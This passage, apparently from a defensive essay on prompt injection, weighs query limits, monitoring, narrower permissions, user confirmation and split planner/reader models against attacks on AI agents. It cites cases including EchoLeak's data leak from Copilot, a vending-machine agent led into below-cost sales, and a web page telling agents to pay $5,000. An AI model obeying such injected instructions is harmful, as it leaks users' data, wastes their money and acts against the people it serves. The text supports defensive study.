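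An attacker can also get around a query limit by opening more accounts. Raff and colleagues recommend making people register with a credit card or obtain an access key, so that getting in takes more effort or risk than attacking the model. This discourages casual attackers and makes bulk attacks more expensive. It does less to deter criminals with stolen cards, and some honest users will leave because they have no card or don't want to identify themselves. A strict limit also inconveniences customers who legitimately need to send many queries.

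Watching for suspicious patterns disrupts ordinary customers less. Eykholt and colleagues argue that attackers' test queries stand out from normal use and that simple detection can stop existing attacks before they succeed. They found that all 31 defences against evasion in IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a free software library, either filtered inputs or changed the model's performance, and that none included a check for attackers who were still experimenting.

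Limits and monitoring won't help if the attacker experiments somewhere else. He can test malware on his own copy of an antivirus program, or a prompt injection on his own account with the same assistant, and send the victim only the finished version.

### Fewer permissions

Limiting what an agent may do reduces the harm from a successful attack, even if the attacker is an expert with a new method. The agent that sorted problem reports for Cline had to read and label them, but it didn't need any route to the token for publishing new versions. Without that route, the attacker's instruction might only have mislabelled a report.

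Ordinary code can also restrict the actions an agent needs. At OpenAI's office vending machine, a rule that rejected any price below cost would have blocked GPT-Red's 50-cent sales, however convincing its message was. Protecting the other customer's order would have required a separate rule about who may cancel an order.

Attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment but sometimes succeeded when it operated a computer through its screen. The restrictions may explain part of this difference, but the two settings differed in more than the agent's permissions.

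Narrower permissions make an assistant less convenient. An assistant that can see only one project's folder can't answer a question about another project, and somebody has to decide which folders it needs. Companies often give an agent all of its user's permissions to avoid that work. The wide access that made Copilot useful also made EchoLeak dangerous. Narrower permissions also limit what an ordinary intruder can do after taking over the agent's account.

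### Asking the user first

An agent can also prepare an action and wait for a person to approve it. Gilmer and colleagues considered an attacker who hides a voice command in a television advertisement, perhaps telling an assistant to unlock a door or buy something. They noted that the attack makes sense only if the assistant doesn't confirm the command aloud, because the owner might be in the room and hear it.

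Asking the user to confirm an action works best when the action is obviously wrong. One web page instructed agents to pay $5,000 to a stranger's PayPal account, which few people would approve. A $3 developer licence is harder to judge, especially if the agent explains that it needs the licence to fix an error. With confirmation, the attacker must fool the user as well as the model, which is easier for an experienced fraudster than for a beginner who copies text from the internet.

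Frequent approval requests also make people careless. Suppose an agent asks for approval 40 times a day, and one request in 10,000 comes from an attacker. The user will see a malicious request about once every 250 days, after approving thousands of harmless ones. If he spends ten seconds on each, he also loses almost seven minutes a day, and he may decide to turn the requests off, as Claude for Chrome's "Act without asking" mode allows. A better compromise is to ask only about actions that are hard to undo or that send something outside the company, such as payments to new recipients.

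Ordinary software should write the confirmation message from the actual command, because a fooled agent may describe the action falsely. The software must also check that a person clicked, which Claude for Chrome failed to do. Confirmation can't stop a leak that happens without a visible action. EchoLeak sent out its data when the browser loaded an image, so Copilot never reached a point where it would have asked for confirmation.

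### Keeping strangers' text out of decisions

Marking off untrusted text in the prompt, as Spotlighting does, hardly slows an attacker who adapts. Choosing the wording of a protective prompt more carefully didn't help much against jailbreaks either. RPO uses gradients to find such a prompt, and two of the attacks by Nasr and colleagues beat it 98% and 96% of the time.

A stronger separation uses two models with different jobs. Suppose a user asks an agent to find the amount of Anna's invoice in her latest email and pay it to the account already on file. The work could go like this:

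1. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes the steps, before anything opens the email.
2. A reading model, which has no tools, gets the email and returns the amount.
3. Ordinary code checks that the answer is a number below a set limit and makes the payment to the account on file.

An attacker who puts instructions in the email can still make the reading model return the wrong amount. But he can't change the recipient or add a step that forwards the user's files, because nothing he writes reaches the planning model. This protection doesn't depend on recognising the attack, so an expert's new trick achieves no more than a copied one. To do more, the attacker would have to find a flaw in the ordinary code, as the researchers who discovered EchoLeak did with Microsoft's link filter. That takes conventional security skill, and programmers can repair the flaw once they know about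 it.

This design makes the agent less flexible. If the user says "do whatever Anna asks in her email", the planning model can't write the steps without knowing what Anna wrote. The developer then has to refuse the task, let the email influence the plan, or ask the user to approve each step. The developer also has to define which kinds of answer the reading model may return. An attacker can do little with a number or a date, but a free-text summary can carry his instructions to whatever model reads it next.

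Some decisions can't be separated from the untrusted text. A recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs wants the applicant's words to affect the score, so the model has to read them. The developer can prevent a hidden instruction from sending emails or opening other applicants' files. But the instruction may still get the applicant a better score than he deserves, and the recruiter would have to read the CV himself to find out.
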